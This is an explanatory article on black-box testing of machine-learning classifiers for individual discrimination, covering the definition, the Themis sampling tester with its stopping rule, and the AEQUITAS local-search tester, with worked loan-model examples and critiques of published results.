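# Black-box testing of machine-learning models for individual discrimination

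## What individual discrimination is and what a black-box tester can see

Black-box testing for individual discrimination is a branch of software testing for models that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who gets an interview, or who counts as likely to reoffend. A tester, usually itself a program, runs a trained model on invented people to find someone whom the model would treat differently if that person's gender, race or age were different and everything else stayed the same. "Black-box" means that the tester works from the model's outputs alone, without access to its code or weights. The subject took shape in 2017, when *Fairness Testing*, by Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, gave a definition that could be tested automatically and introduced Themis, a program built around it. Later testers keep the definition and differ mainly in how they choose which people to invent.

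### The definition

A protected attribute is an input, such as gender, race or age, that should not change the decision. The law or the tester's user decides which attributes to protect. Galhotra and colleagues note that some programs should discriminate, such as one that tells cats from dogs. A person's profile is the set of values of all their unprotected attributes.

Write f for the model, p for the protected values and n for the profile, so that an input is x = (p, n). The input x is a discriminatory instance if there is another input x′ = (p′, n), with the same profile and different protected values, such that

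f(p, n) ≠ f(p′, n).

Many papers shorten "individual discriminatory instance" to IDI. If a model returns a number instead of a yes or no, even a tiny difference between outputs would count as discrimination under this formula. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) therefore requires |f(x) − f(x′)| > γ, where the user of the tester sets the threshold γ. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) traces a line of testers back to the 2017 definition.

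A small loan model makes the definition concrete. Income and savings each run from 0 to 9, gender is 0 or 1, and the model grants a loan if

income + savings + 3 × gender ≥ 12.

An applicant of gender 1 needs income and savings that add up to 9, while an applicant of gender 0 needs 12. The two get different answers exactly when the sum is 9, 10 or 11. Ten profiles have a sum of 9, nine have a sum of 10 and eight have a sum of 11, so 27 of the 100 profiles are discriminatory. (Each of them yields two discriminatory instances, one per gender, so the count is 54 if one counts inputs out of 200.)

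This is a narrow definition of individual fairness. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 100 papers, also describes two broader ones. Fairness through awareness requires that similar people get similar outcomes, so testers need a way to measure similarity. Counterfactual fairness compares a person's outcome with the one they would have received had they belonged to another group, including any changes to the rest of their profile that would have followed. That requires a causal model of the attributes, which testers seldom have. The narrow definition is much easier to test, but it ignores the links between protected and other attributes. A model that doesn't take gender as an input will therefore always pass a test for gender discrimination, even if it can infer gender from proxies such as occupation or address.

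### Groups and individuals

A more familiar way to look for discrimination is to compare the share of men who get a loan with the share of women who do. In the loan example, 28 of the 100 profiles get a loan when gender is set to 0, and 55 do when it is set to 1. The gap of 27 percentage points equals the share of discriminatory profiles because every decision that changes with gender changes in the same direction.

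A modified version of the model gives the three extra points to gender 1 when income is larger than savings, to gender 0 when savings are larger than income, and to nobody when they are equal. Only the applicant of gender 1 gets the loan with income 6 and savings 4, and only the applicant of gender 0 gets it with income 4 and savings 6. The model favours gender 1 in 13 of the 100 profiles and gender 0 in another 13. Each gender gets 41 loans out of 100, so the gap between the groups is zero even though 26 of the profiles are discriminatory.

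Let u be the share of profiles approved only when gender is 1, and d the share approved only when gender is 0. The gap between the groups is |u − d|, while the share of discriminatory profiles is u + d, which is always at least as large. Galhotra and colleagues prove the same inequality for any set of protected attributes and call the share of discriminatory profiles the causal discrimination score.

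The inequality holds when every profile counts equally for both genders, but real applicants are not distributed that way. Suppose a model uses only income and savings, and older applicants tend to have more of both. The model will then approve older applicants more often, even though it has no discriminatory instances for age. Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of passing the other. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that a search for discriminatory instances typically reports that they exist, while a statistical test can put a level of confidence on a gap between groups.

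### The pair check and its cost

To test one profile, a tester runs the model with every value of the protected attributes and compares the answers. This is the pair check, and it works even when nobody knows the right answer. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and for a loan or a prison sentence there often isn't one. If an applicant gets a loan as a man but not as a woman, at least one of the two decisions is wrong by the standard that gender should not matter, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Chen and colleagues class this as a metamorphic relation, a rule about how two outputs must relate. Similarly, a calculator that returns different values for sin(x) and sin(π − x) has a bug, whatever the true value is.

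Checking a profile for individual discrimination requires extra runs of the model. Each run on one input is a query, which may cost money or take time. Checking a single attribute with two values takes two queries. With several attributes, the numbers of values multiply, so two genders, five races and ten age bands require 100 queries for one profile. The procedure in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), by Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, loops over all combinations and stops at the first answer that differs. Stopping early saves queries only on discriminatory profiles, because the procedure must try every combination for a profile that the model treats fairly.

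In published results, one "test case" often takes more than one query. Agarwal and colleagues count the unique inputs their tester generates but not the extra runs that check each input, so 1,000 test cases take roughly 2,000 queries when the protected attribute is gender, recorded with two values.

Most studies test one protected attribute at a time to limit the work involved, as Du and Chen (2025) note in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*. Such tests can miss some cases of discrimination. For example, if a model approves a certain profile only for young men, it refuses an older woman with that profile. Changing only her age or only her gender still results in a refusal, and the model approves her only when both are changed.

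### Why not test everyone?

Testing the loan model completely takes 200 queries. Real tables have more columns, and the number of possible inputs is the product of the number of values in each column. Du and Chen give this number for eight public datasets. It ranges from 9.2 × 10⁶ for a table of law students to 4.13 × 10¹⁵ for a census table known as KDD.

Exhaustive testing may be practical for some tables. At a thousand queries a second, it would take about two and a half hours for the law school table, eight weeks for the Adult census table, which has 4.81 × 10⁹ inputs, and about 130,000 years for KDD.

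A tester also can't just search the real records. Du and Chen's version of the Adult table holds 45,222 people, about one for every 100,000 possible inputs, and may not include two people who differ only in race or gender. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model can discriminate between two such people even if its training data contain no such pair. The tester therefore has to make up people, and some of them may have combinations of traits that no real person could have.

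### Levels of access

How well a tester can choose its inputs depends on what it can see. At minimum, it sees only the label, which is the model's decision. In the loan example, an applicant with income 4 and savings 4 is refused regardless of gender, and so is one with income 0 and savings 0, so the labels don't distinguish the two profiles.

Some models also return a score, such as a probability. If the loan model returned its total, the applicant with 4 and 4 would get 8 as gender 0 and 11 as gender 1, while the applicant with nothing would get at most 3. The tester could then tell that the first profile is one point away from a discriminatory one. Raising income to 5 would bring the totals to 9 and 12, so the applicant would be refused as gender 0 and get a loan as gender 1.

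A tester with full access to the model can compute the gradient, which is how fast and in which direction the output changes as each input attribute changes. For the loan total, the gradient is 1 for income, 1 for savings and 3 for gender. A tester who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by changing one attribute slightly and observing how the score changes. *MAFT* (2024) uses an estimated gradient, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals. If the tester sees only labels, such small changes usually leave the label the same, which gives no information about direction.

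Training data show which profiles are common and give the search a sensible starting point, though they do not reveal how the model works. Researchers disagree about whether a tester that uses them is still black-box. Chen and colleagues say that black-box testing does not use the training data, but Agarwal and colleagues start their search from training records and call their method black-box. Labels also differ for MAFT, which its developers present as black-box but *FairLint-DL* (2026) lists among the white-box methods, those that use a model's internals. It is therefore safer to classify a method by the access it needs than by its label.

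According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a model's owner typically holds its weights and training data. A company that deploys someone else's model has its logs and settings but not its weights, and an outside regulator typically has only inputs, outputs and other observable behaviour. The main argument for black-box testers, even where a gradient would make the search easier, is that the people with the most reason to check a model often cannot inspect its internals. Of the 100 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 53 percent used black-box methods.

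### Searching in two phases

The simplest tester draws profiles at random and runs a pair check on each. The hit rate, the share of draws that succeed, would be 27 percent in the loan example. It may be far lower on a real model, so most search-based testers work in two phases. The global phase searches the whole input space for a first set of discriminatory instances. The local phase uses each of these as a starting point, or seed, and makes small changes to its profile to look for more.

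Udeshi and colleagues, who introduced the tester AEQUITAS, assume that a reasonably robust model gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If such a model treats a man and a woman who have otherwise identical profiles differently, it will probably also do so when both profiles are changed slightly.

The loan model bears this out. Start from any of its 27 discriminatory profiles and move income or savings up or down by one, staying between 0 and 9. There are 100 such steps in all, and 68 of them land on another discriminatory profile. Random steps near a known case thus succeed 68 percent of the time, against 27 percent for random draws from the whole space. (The model has not become any less fair in the meantime. A hit rate from the local phase measures how well the search is going and cannot serve as an estimate of how many people a model discriminates against.)

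The other 32 steps fail because they lower a sum of 9 or raise a sum of 11. A tester that knew which way to move would avoid all of them. Local guidance is knowledge of which attribute to change at a given input, and in which direction. In this toy case, perfect guidance raises the hit rate from 68 to 100 percent, a smaller gain than the one from searching locally at all. Only experiments can show whether the same is true of real models with a dozen or more attributes and curved decision boundaries.

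A tester without gradients can get some guidance from a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the outputs of the model under test. The usual choice is a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of conditions until it reaches an output. In a tree for the loan model, one path might lead from gender 0, income below 6 and savings below 6 to a refusal. The tester can inspect the tree, unlike the original model, so it can reverse one condition and construct an input that fits the altered path. Agarwal and colleagues build their trees with LIME, a method that explains a single decision by trying many inputs close to the original and fitting a simple model to the results. Fitting a surrogate takes queries, and because it is only an approximation, any input it suggests still has to pass a pair check on the real model.

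### The standard datasets

Researchers in this field usually train a classifier on a public data table and then test it. They rarely test a system that a bank or court actually uses. Four tables appear repeatedly in these experiments.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Protected attributes | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income | whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 32,561 to 48,842 | sex, race, age | 4.81 × 10⁹ |
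| German credit | whether an applicant is a good credit risk | 1,000 | sex, age | 8.85 × 10⁹ |
| Bank marketing | whether a customer will take out a deposit | 30,488 to 45,211 | age | no figure in Du and Chen |
| COMPAS | whether a defendant will reoffend | about 6,170 | sex, race | 1.45 × 10⁸ |

The record counts come from Agarwal and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Du and Chen. The sizes of the input spaces come from Du and Chen. The ranges show that two papers using the Adult data may have used different versions of it, which is one reason to be careful when comparing hit rates between papers. Income prediction, the task of the Adult table, appears in 49 of the 100 papers in the survey, and credit risk in 33. The COMPAS records come from a single county in Florida in 2013 and 2014.

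### Use in practice

Software teams seem to make little use of any of this. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people working on four AI projects at one large South American software company. The teams' fairness testing was mostly ad hoc. They adjusted models over repeated rounds, altered or simulated data, and watched general measures such as accuracy, but rarely used tools from the research literature. Interviewees complained of short deadlines, unrepresentative data, and a lack of suitable tools and colleagues who knew the subject. One company cannot represent the whole industry, and a tester built for tables of applicants would have been little help on three of the four projects, which dealt with sign language, facial recognition or language models.

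Part of the difficulty is getting the tools to work. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried 41 fairness-testing tools, allowing two hours to install each one and get it working. They succeeded with five and failed with the other 36, including Themis and AEQUITAS.

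## Random sampling in Themis

Themis estimates how often a model discriminates by generating random profiles of people and running a pair check on each one. Galhotra and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and *Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a second version with a graphical interface. Each draw is independent, so finding a discriminatory profile does not affect later draws. Themis has no local phase and builds no surrogate, which makes it a natural baseline for testers that use them.

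### The procedure

The user needs a copy of the program that they can run and an input schema, which lists all the program's attributes and the values each can take. Themis handles only categories, so numbers such as age or income have to go into bands. The user picks the protected attributes, a margin of error ε and a level of confidence. Themis then works as follows:

1. Pick a value for each unprotected attribute at random, with all values equally likely. Together they form a profile.
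2. Run the model on this profile with the different combinations of protected values. If the cache, a store of earlier answers, already holds a result, use that instead.
3. Count the profile as discriminatory as soon as two answers differ.
4. Work out p, the share of the r profiles so far that were discriminatory.
5. If r is above a preset minimum and z × √(p(1 − p)/r) is below ε, stop and report p. Otherwise draw another profile, up to a preset maximum.

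The number z comes from the normal distribution and depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95 percent and 2.576 for 99 percent.

The result is an estimate of the causal discrimination score, the share of profiles that are discriminatory. Counting inputs instead of profiles gives the same share. Themis can also estimate the group score by drawing a separate random sample for each protected group and subtracting the lowest approval rate from the highest.

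Angell and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a loan program a few lines long. Green and orange applicants get a loan if they earn more than $50,000. Everyone else gets one unless they earn between $50,000 and $100,000. Race therefore matters in the two lower income bands but not in the top one. If the three bands are equally likely, the exact causal score for race is two thirds, and Themis reported 66.9 percent. Comparing approval rates by race would have shown no difference, because applicants of every race get loans in two of the three bands. Themis also lists the pairs behind the score, such as an orange man in the middle band who gets a loan and an otherwise identical blue man who doesn't, so a developer can trace both runs through the code.

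The cache saves the most work when a user wants several scores, because Themis can reuse one run of the model for the group score, the causal score and several choices of protected attributes. Repeated draws also require no extra runs, though they leave duplicates in the list of tests.

### When Themis stops

The stopping rule can be rearranged to give the number of draws:

r > z² × p(1 − p) / ε²

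With 99 percent confidence and a margin of error of ±0.05, z²/ε² is about 2,654, so the number of draws depends only on p.

| Observed rate p | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 664 |
| 27% | 524 |
| 10% | 239 |
| 5% | 127 |
| 1% | 27 |

The formula does not include the size of the input space, so estimating the rate for a table with 10¹⁵ possible inputs takes no more draws than estimating it for the loan model in the previous section, which has 200 possible inputs and a true rate of 27 percent.

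The rule can stop sampling too early when the discrimination rate is low. If a model discriminates against 1 percent of profiles, the chance that 27 draws contain no cases of discrimination is 0.99²⁷, or about 76 percent. The observed rate p is then zero, so p(1 − p) is also zero and the formula gives an error of zero regardless of the number of draws. Without a minimum number of draws, Themis would stop if the first profile showed no discrimination and report that the model never discriminates.

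The stated margin therefore holds only if the minimum number of draws is large enough. Galhotra and colleagues include a minimum in their algorithm, called SAMPLING_THRESHOLD, but give no value for it. About 90 draws would be enough to support the margin, because a model with a discrimination rate of 5 percent or more would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing no cases in 90 draws. Even then, an estimate of zero with a margin of five points does not distinguish a model that never discriminates from one that does so 1 percent of the time. Distinguishing them requires a much smaller ε.

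A subtler problem is that Themis checks its margin after every draw. Each check has a small chance of being wrong, and the chances accumulate. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents a related tool that also samples until it can give an answer, and corrects for the repeated checks. If δ is the permitted chance of error, its margin after n draws is

ε = √((3/5 × log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + 5/9 × log(24/δ)) / n)

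and this holds no matter how the data influence the decision to stop. For a margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 2,800 draws at any rate, over five times as many as Themis would make at 27 percent. Themis's "99 percent confidence" is thus only approximate. Its rule also introduces a small bias. When the true rate is under 50 percent, samples that happen to contain few cases stop sooner, so the average estimate comes out slightly too low. Fixing the number of draws in advance removes both problems.

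### The chance of finding rare cases

If a share p of profiles is discriminatory, the probability that n random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the loan model's rate of 27 percent, ten random draws have a 96 percent chance of including at least one discriminatory input. At a rate of 1 percent, a tester needs 299 draws for a 95 percent chance, and at one in 10,000 the tester needs about 30,000. A low rate can still mean many discriminatory inputs, since 1 percent of the 4.81 × 10⁹ possible inputs in the Adult table is 48 million.

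Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 in the same formula and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with n clean draws at 95 percent confidence. For all but very small n, this is close to 3/n, so the rate could still be as high as 1 percent after 300 clean draws and about 11 percent after 27. Clean draws cannot show that a model never discriminates unless they cover the whole input space.

### Skipping sets of attributes

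Adding a protected attribute can never lower the causal discrimination score. Suppose that changing only an applicant's gender changes the decision. If the user now protects race as well as gender, Themis still compares that applicant with the same counterpart, as well as some new ones, so every applicant who counted toward the score before still does.

A user may want Themis to find every set of attributes whose discrimination score exceeds some threshold θ. The number of sets roughly doubles with each additional attribute, from 8,191 for 13 attributes to over a million for 20. Themis starts with single attributes and moves on to pairs, triples and so on. Once a set exceeds the threshold, all larger sets that contain it must exceed it too, so Themis can skip them, which Galhotra and colleagues call pruning.

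In the loan model, changing gender alters the decision for 27 percent of inputs, and changing savings does so for 80 percent, as does changing income. With θ at 75 percent, these three scores settle the matter for all seven possible sets, since each of the other four contains income or savings. (A bank wants income and savings to matter, of course. The search covers every attribute alike and leaves the user to decide which results are a cause for concern.)

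Pruning does not help a user who only wants the score for gender. It works best on models that discriminate a lot, because small sets of characteristics then exceed the threshold early and many larger sets don't need to be tested.

Galhotra and colleagues measured how much pruning reduced the number of tests, with θ at 75 percent, 99 percent confidence and a margin of 0.05. The average reduction was 148-fold for causal scores and 2,849-fold for group scores, but a few very large reductions dominate these averages. The 16 causal results range from 1.2-fold to 735-fold, and five are below threefold. Their geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, is 26.4-fold.

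Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile with the algorithm. For one model trained on the German credit data, lowering θ from 0.7 to 0.6 reportedly cut the number of tests from 3,413 to 10. But the search begins by testing each of the model's 20 attributes separately, which takes at least 21 different inputs. Either a "test" means something other than one run of the model, or the search left some attributes out.

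### Results on 20 models

In the main experiment, Galhotra and colleagues trained eight learning systems in different ways to produce 20 models. Four of the systems, which produced 12 of the models, came from research on avoiding discrimination. The other four used standard machine-learning libraries and were not designed to be fair. They trained the census models on about 15,500 people from the Adult table, half of them with incomes over $50,000, and the credit models on 600 people from the German credit table, half of them good credit risks.

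The clearest case of discrimination that a group comparison misses was a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender. Its designers aimed for equal outcomes between groups and largely achieved them, with a group score for gender of 0.52 percent, but its causal score was 11.27 percent. Like the modified loan model in the previous section, the tree favoured men on some profiles and women on others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. It was not designed to avoid discrimination by race, and its causal score for race was 38.40 percent.

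The tree scored 11.2 percent for gender alone, 36.6 percent for race alone, and 52.5 percent for gender and race together. The first two scores add up to 47.8 percent, so for at least 4.7 percent of inputs, the decision changes only when both attributes change. A tester that varies one attribute at a time would miss these inputs.

Adding marital status raised the score to 77.2 percent. Galhotra and colleagues read this as a sign that software can seem fair overall while discriminating heavily within smaller groups. That may be true of this tree, but the rise is weak evidence for it, because adding an attribute cannot lower the score.

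The highest score was 98.1 percent, for country and race together, in a standard model trained on the census data. The same model scored only 0.05 percent for race alone. Changing both attributes is equivalent to changing country and then race, so if the decision changes overall, it must change at one of those steps. Since it almost never changes with race, it must often change with country. Yet the paper lists the single attributes and pairs that score at least 5 percent, and country alone is not listed for this model. The three results are inconsistent, so the 98.1 percent should be treated with caution.

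The standard models typically discriminated less than the ones designed for fairness, except in the case of logistic regression. The comparison covered only two datasets and a handful of methods, so it is weak evidence about fairness methods in general, but it does show that models designed for fairness still need to be tested for discrimination.

### Group scores that are too high

Seven group scores in Galhotra and colleagues' table of results exceed the causal scores for the same attributes, which should never happen under the inequality in the previous section.

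| Model | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression designed to ignore race, census | gender | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Standard logistic regression, credit | gender | 3.94% | 2.41% |
| Logistic regression designed to ignore race, census | race | 2.10% | 1.13% |
| Naive Bayes designed to ignore race, census | gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Decision tree designed to ignore race, census | race | 2.28% | 1.78% |
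| Standard model labelled F, census | race | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Decision tree designed to ignore race, census | gender | 5.84% | 5.80% |

Sampling error is the most likely cause. Themis draws separate samples for the two scores, so the estimates can break the rule. If it computed both scores from the same profiles, each run with every protected value, the rule would hold in the sample as well. Noise also tends to inflate group scores, because they are the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If two groups both have approval rates of 50 percent and Themis draws 664 people from each, their sampled rates will differ by 2.2 percentage points on average. In *FairLay-ML*, Yu (2023) uses Themis to check whether changes to a set of models had made them fairer, and also notes that random sampling adds noise to the group scores.

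If this table used the same five-point margin as the pruning experiment, chance could easily explain all seven rows. But the table also reports several scores as below 0.01 percent, and supporting such a claim would take about 30,000 clean draws. With samples of that size, the largest excess, 1.70 points, would be about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Galhotra and colleagues don't state the margin they used for this table, so we can't tell whether chance explains the rows. For the naive Bayes model, a mix-up may be the better explanation, since another table in the paper gives the model's causal score for gender as 35.2 percent.

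Differences of a point or two in these results are therefore not worth interpreting. The gap between 0.52 and 11.27 percent is much safer to interpret because it is larger than sampling error would plausibly produce, even with a five-point margin. The causal score in the second table is also close to the higher figure, at 11.2 percent.

### Choosing a population

Themis gives every possible input the same weight. Galhotra and colleagues write that changing gender flipped the output for more than 11 percent of "individuals", but these were random combinations of attribute values, not people in the census. Yu points out that uniform draws are unlikely to match the real population. Some combinations are also impossible. The Adult table records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing only a husband's gender produces a female husband. *Fairness Invariants* avoids this by changing such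 linked attributes along with the protected one.

Galhotra and colleagues offer another workaround, apparent discrimination, which is the group or causal score for a chosen part of the input space, such as a bank's own customers. The user supplies either a set of test inputs or an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in practice.

The choice of population can greatly change the result. In the loan model, the causal score for gender is 27 percent over all profiles. Among applicants whose income and savings are both between 4 and 6, seven of the nine profiles (78 percent) are discriminatory. Among applicants with both at 4 or below, none are, because the model refuses them all. A bank with only poor applicants would therefore find no discrimination in its records, and would have no warning that the model would discriminate if richer people began to apply.

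Restricting the population can also reveal discrimination that a causal score misses. Amazon's software for deciding where to offer free same-day delivery did not explicitly consider race, so changing race could not have changed its decisions. But its other inputs were correlated with race, and so were its decisions. A group score computed on real neighbourhoods would detect this correlation.

Themis does not give a confidence level for an apparent score, because the score's accuracy depends on how accurately the user describes the population. Galhotra and colleagues did not evaluate this option in their experiments.

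### What random sampling is good for

Random sampling works well for estimating how often a model discriminates. With a fixed number of draws, the estimate is unbiased, its margin of error is easy to calculate, and the method requires only the model's labels. A search that concentrates on regions where discrimination seems likely is less suited to estimating this rate.

Random sampling is a poor way to collect discriminatory profiles. A developer who wants 1,000 of them, perhaps to retrain the model on them, needs about 3,700 draws if 27 percent of profiles are discriminatory, 100,000 if 1 percent are, and ten million if 0.01 percent are. Each draw takes at least two queries. AEQUITAS, which appeared a year after Themis, improves on this by adding a local phase.

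Researchers still use Themis to collect cases. *Fairness Invariants*, published in October 2026, used a version of Themis written by the developers of AFT, a later tester. It ran this version for 60 minutes to find discriminatory instances in neural networks with 10 to 318 neurons, and combined these instances with the output of two other testers. Models this small run so quickly on a local computer that even a low hit rate can yield plenty of cases in an hour, which would not be true of a model behind a paid or rate-limited service.

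## Random sampling and local perturbation in AEQUITAS

AEQUITAS draws random profiles, as Themis does, but only to find its first few discriminatory ones. It then changes these profiles one small step at a time and runs a pair check after each step. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call it the first fairness tester to search in two phases. (An unrelated toolkit for auditing bias, which *Aequitas Flow* (2024) builds on, has the same name.)

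The tester needs only the model's labels and the range of each attribute to search for discriminatory inputs. The user can set the search to stop after it finds a certain number of these inputs or runs for a certain time.

### The two phases

The global phase draws inputs uniformly at random, runs a pair check on each and keeps the discriminatory ones as seeds, which the local phase needs to start. Udeshi and colleagues argue that this will almost certainly find a seed if the model discriminates at all, and give the example of a model that discriminates on 1 percent of inputs. Finding a seed is less certain at lower rates. For one of the models they tested, only 0.18 percent of random inputs were discriminatory, so 1,000 draws would yield no seed about one time in six, and 2,000 draws about 3 percent of the time.

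In the local phase, each unprotected attribute has two probabilities. The first, a, is the chance that the next step changes this attribute, and it starts out equal for all attributes. The second, d, is the chance that such a step lowers the attribute instead of raising it, and it starts at 0.5. From each seed, AEQUITAS then works as follows:

1. Pick an attribute at random, using the values of a.
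2. Lower it by 1 with probability d. Otherwise, raise it by 1.
3. Run a pair check on the new profile and save the profile if it is discriminatory.
4. Update the probabilities, if the variant in use does so.
5. Take the next step from the new profile, whether or not it was discriminatory.

After a fixed number of steps, the search moves to the next seed and keeps the current probabilities.

### The three variants

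AEQUITAS random never updates a or d, so it chooses the attribute and direction at each step without using the results of earlier steps. Its only advantage over Themis is that it starts from an input where the model is known to discriminate.

AEQUITAS semi-directed updates d for the attribute it has just changed. The user sets the size of the update, a constant Δ.

| Step taken | New profile is discriminatory | New profile is not discriminatory |
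|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 | d rises by Δ | d falls by Δ |
| Up by 1 | d falls by Δ | d rises by Δ |

A success thus makes the same direction more likely next time, and a failure makes the opposite direction more likely. The value of d always stays between 0 and 1. (The paper's prose describes a different rule, in which d rises after any success, but that would favour downward steps even when upward ones were working. The table follows the paper's pseudocode.)

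AEQUITAS fully-directed updates d in the same way and also updates a, each attribute's probability of selection. After a success, it adds a constant to the attribute's probability, then divides all the probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. With 12 unprotected attributes and a constant of 0.001, one success raises an attribute's probability of selection from 8.33 to 8.42 percent.

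Udeshi and colleagues tried a few values and used 0.001 for both constants. They warn that a large constant can make the search overshoot and miss a discriminatory region, while a very small one makes the directed variants behave like the random one.

### Why neighbours might also be discriminatory

The local phase rests on the premise that models are fairly smooth, so the neighbours of a discriminatory profile are often discriminatory too. Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny change to some inputs, known as adversarial inputs, alters the output a lot, but they argue that such inputs are rare and take special techniques to find.

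Local perturbation can fail to find more discriminatory inputs because the two members of every discriminatory pair lie on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. At least one of them may be very close to it, so even a small step can change the model's decision for that person. Whether neighbours are also discriminatory therefore depends on how much the protected attribute affects the model's output compared with a single step.

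In the loan model, gender is worth three points, so the discriminatory profiles form a band of sums from 9 to 11. If we ignore the edges of the table, two in three single steps from a profile in this band stay inside it, because only steps down from 9 or up from 11 leave it.

Now suppose that gender is worth only one point and the threshold is 10. An applicant of gender 1 needs a sum of at least 9 and an applicant of gender 0 needs at least 10, so only the ten profiles with a sum of exactly 9 are discriminatory. Every first step from a seed leaves the band. Half of the second steps return to it, but half of those undo the first step. Over two steps, the search finds one new discriminatory profile every eight steps on average, hardly better than random sampling, which finds one every ten draws.

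The same reasoning works for any model that adds up weighted attributes and compares the total with a threshold. If the protected attribute is worth g points and a step on some other attribute is worth w points, the step succeeds with probability

1 − |w| / |g|

or never, if w is at least as large as g. This assumes that the seeds are spread evenly across the band. A step on an attribute that the model ignores always succeeds, because w is zero.

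Local search therefore gains least on models where the protected attribute has little influence, and random sampling also finds few cases in those models. Smaller steps would help, and the code repository *Aequitas* lists step size as a setting, but many attributes take only whole numbers, so their steps can't be smaller than 1.

When a table stores categories as numbers, the order of the numbers is arbitrary, so smoothness gives no reason to expect similar decisions for neighbouring values. A step of one year in age is small, but a step of one in occupation may change a farmer into a manager.

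### How little guidance the search gets

The only feedback the directed variants use is whether each step succeeded. In the loan model, the pair check returns a refusal for gender 0 and a loan for gender 1 at sums of 9, 10 and 11, so the answers don't show whether the search is in the middle of the band or at an edge. If the model returned scores, the totals would be 9 and 12 at the lower edge and 11 and 14 at the upper edge, which would show which way to go.

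The search can't learn the right direction by trial and error, because that direction differs between the two edges, while all seeds share one value of d for income and another for savings. At a sum of 9, a step up succeeds and a step down fails, and both results make upward steps more likely. At a sum of 11, the results are reversed and make downward steps more likely, so the two effects cancel out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, also criticise AEQUITAS for using one distribution for all inputs.

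Learning is also slow. With Δ at 0.001, moving d from 0.5 to 1 takes 500 more updates in one direction than in the other. The programs that Udeshi and colleagues released allow 1,000 local steps per seed, or about 83 per attribute if spread evenly over 12 attributes. Even if all 83 steps changed d in the same direction, a single seed could only move it from 0.5 to about 0.58. Moving it further requires several seeds that change d in the same direction.

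AEQUITAS has a better chance of learning useful attribute probabilities. If the model ignores an attribute, changing it leaves a discriminatory profile discriminatory at every seed, so sharing this information between seeds does no harm. The search can then produce many discriminatory profiles that differ only in attributes the model ignores. These are easy to find, but they give a developer little help in finding where else the model discriminates.

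The last limitation is that the search continues from failed points. Once it has left the band, most steps fail in both directions and give no clue about the way back. Suppose that a step past the edge of the loan table leaves the profile unchanged. An undirected walk will then, in the long run, spend equal time on all 100 profiles, and its hit rate will fall from about 67 percent on the first step to the 27 percent of random sampling. Going back to the last discriminatory profile after each failure would keep the rate near 67 percent, and it requires no information beyond the labels. (In a table this small, the search would soon run out of new profiles to find.)

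### Results on six classifiers

Udeshi and colleagues trained six income classifiers on about 32,000 records from the Adult census table and tested them for discrimination by gender only. Five came from the Python library scikit-learn: a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest made of many trees, an ensemble that combines a forest with a tree, and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The sixth, Fair SVM, adds fairness constraints to the SVM.

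The table shows what percentage of the generated inputs were discriminatory, and how many seconds it took to generate 10,000 discriminatory inputs.

| Model | Random draws | AEQUITAS random | Semi-directed | Fully-directed | Seconds, random draws | Seconds, fully-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45% | 39.4% | 65.2% | 70.32% | 1,590 | 228 |
| SVM | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.574% | 1.22% | 7,160 | 2,190 |
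| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.15% | 2.39% | 2.90% | 6,157 | 208 |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.3% | 21.7% | 35.0% | 9,563 | 1,145 |
| Decision tree | 0.485% | 2.33% | 2.89% | 6.65% | 1,035 | 254 |
| Ensemble | 8.23% | 22.3% | 36.1% | 37.9% | 6,369 | 989 |

The fully-directed variant's hit rate was 4 to 20 times that of random draws, and 9.7 times on average. The variant also took 83 percent less time on average to reach 10,000 hits. The improvements in time and hit rate don't match closely, though. For the neural network, the hit rate was 8 times as high but the time was one-thirtieth as long, so the runs must have differed in something besides the hit rate.

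The fully-directed search's hit rate varied widely across the six models. It was at least 35 percent on the three models where random draws had a hit rate above 3 percent, and below 7 percent on the three where random draws had a hit rate below 0.5 percent. This would be expected if fairer models have narrower discriminatory bands, although six models are too few to establish a pattern. For the plain SVM, almost 99 percent of even the best variant's inputs were not discriminatory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neighbours of a discriminatory instance are usually discriminatory too.

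Comparing the three variants also separates the benefit of searching locally from the benefit of guidance. Moving from random draws to AEQUITAS random multiplied the hit rate by 4.3 (the geometric mean over the six models). Moving from AEQUITAS random to fully-directed, which adds guidance, multiplied it by another 1.9. Most of the gain thus came from searching locally. But AEQUITAS's guidance is weak, so better guidance might add more.

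Learning which attribute to change seems to have helped more than learning the direction, at least for four of the models. For the plain SVM, learning directions raised the hit rate by 8 percent, and learning attributes as well raised it by a further 113 percent. For the decision tree, the gains were 24 and 130 percent. Fair SVM and the ensemble showed the opposite pattern, with gains of over 60 percent from directions and under 10 percent from attributes. (The paper puts the largest gain from semi-directed to fully-directed at 56.7 percent. That figure appears to divide the decision tree's improvement by the higher hit rate instead of the lower one.)

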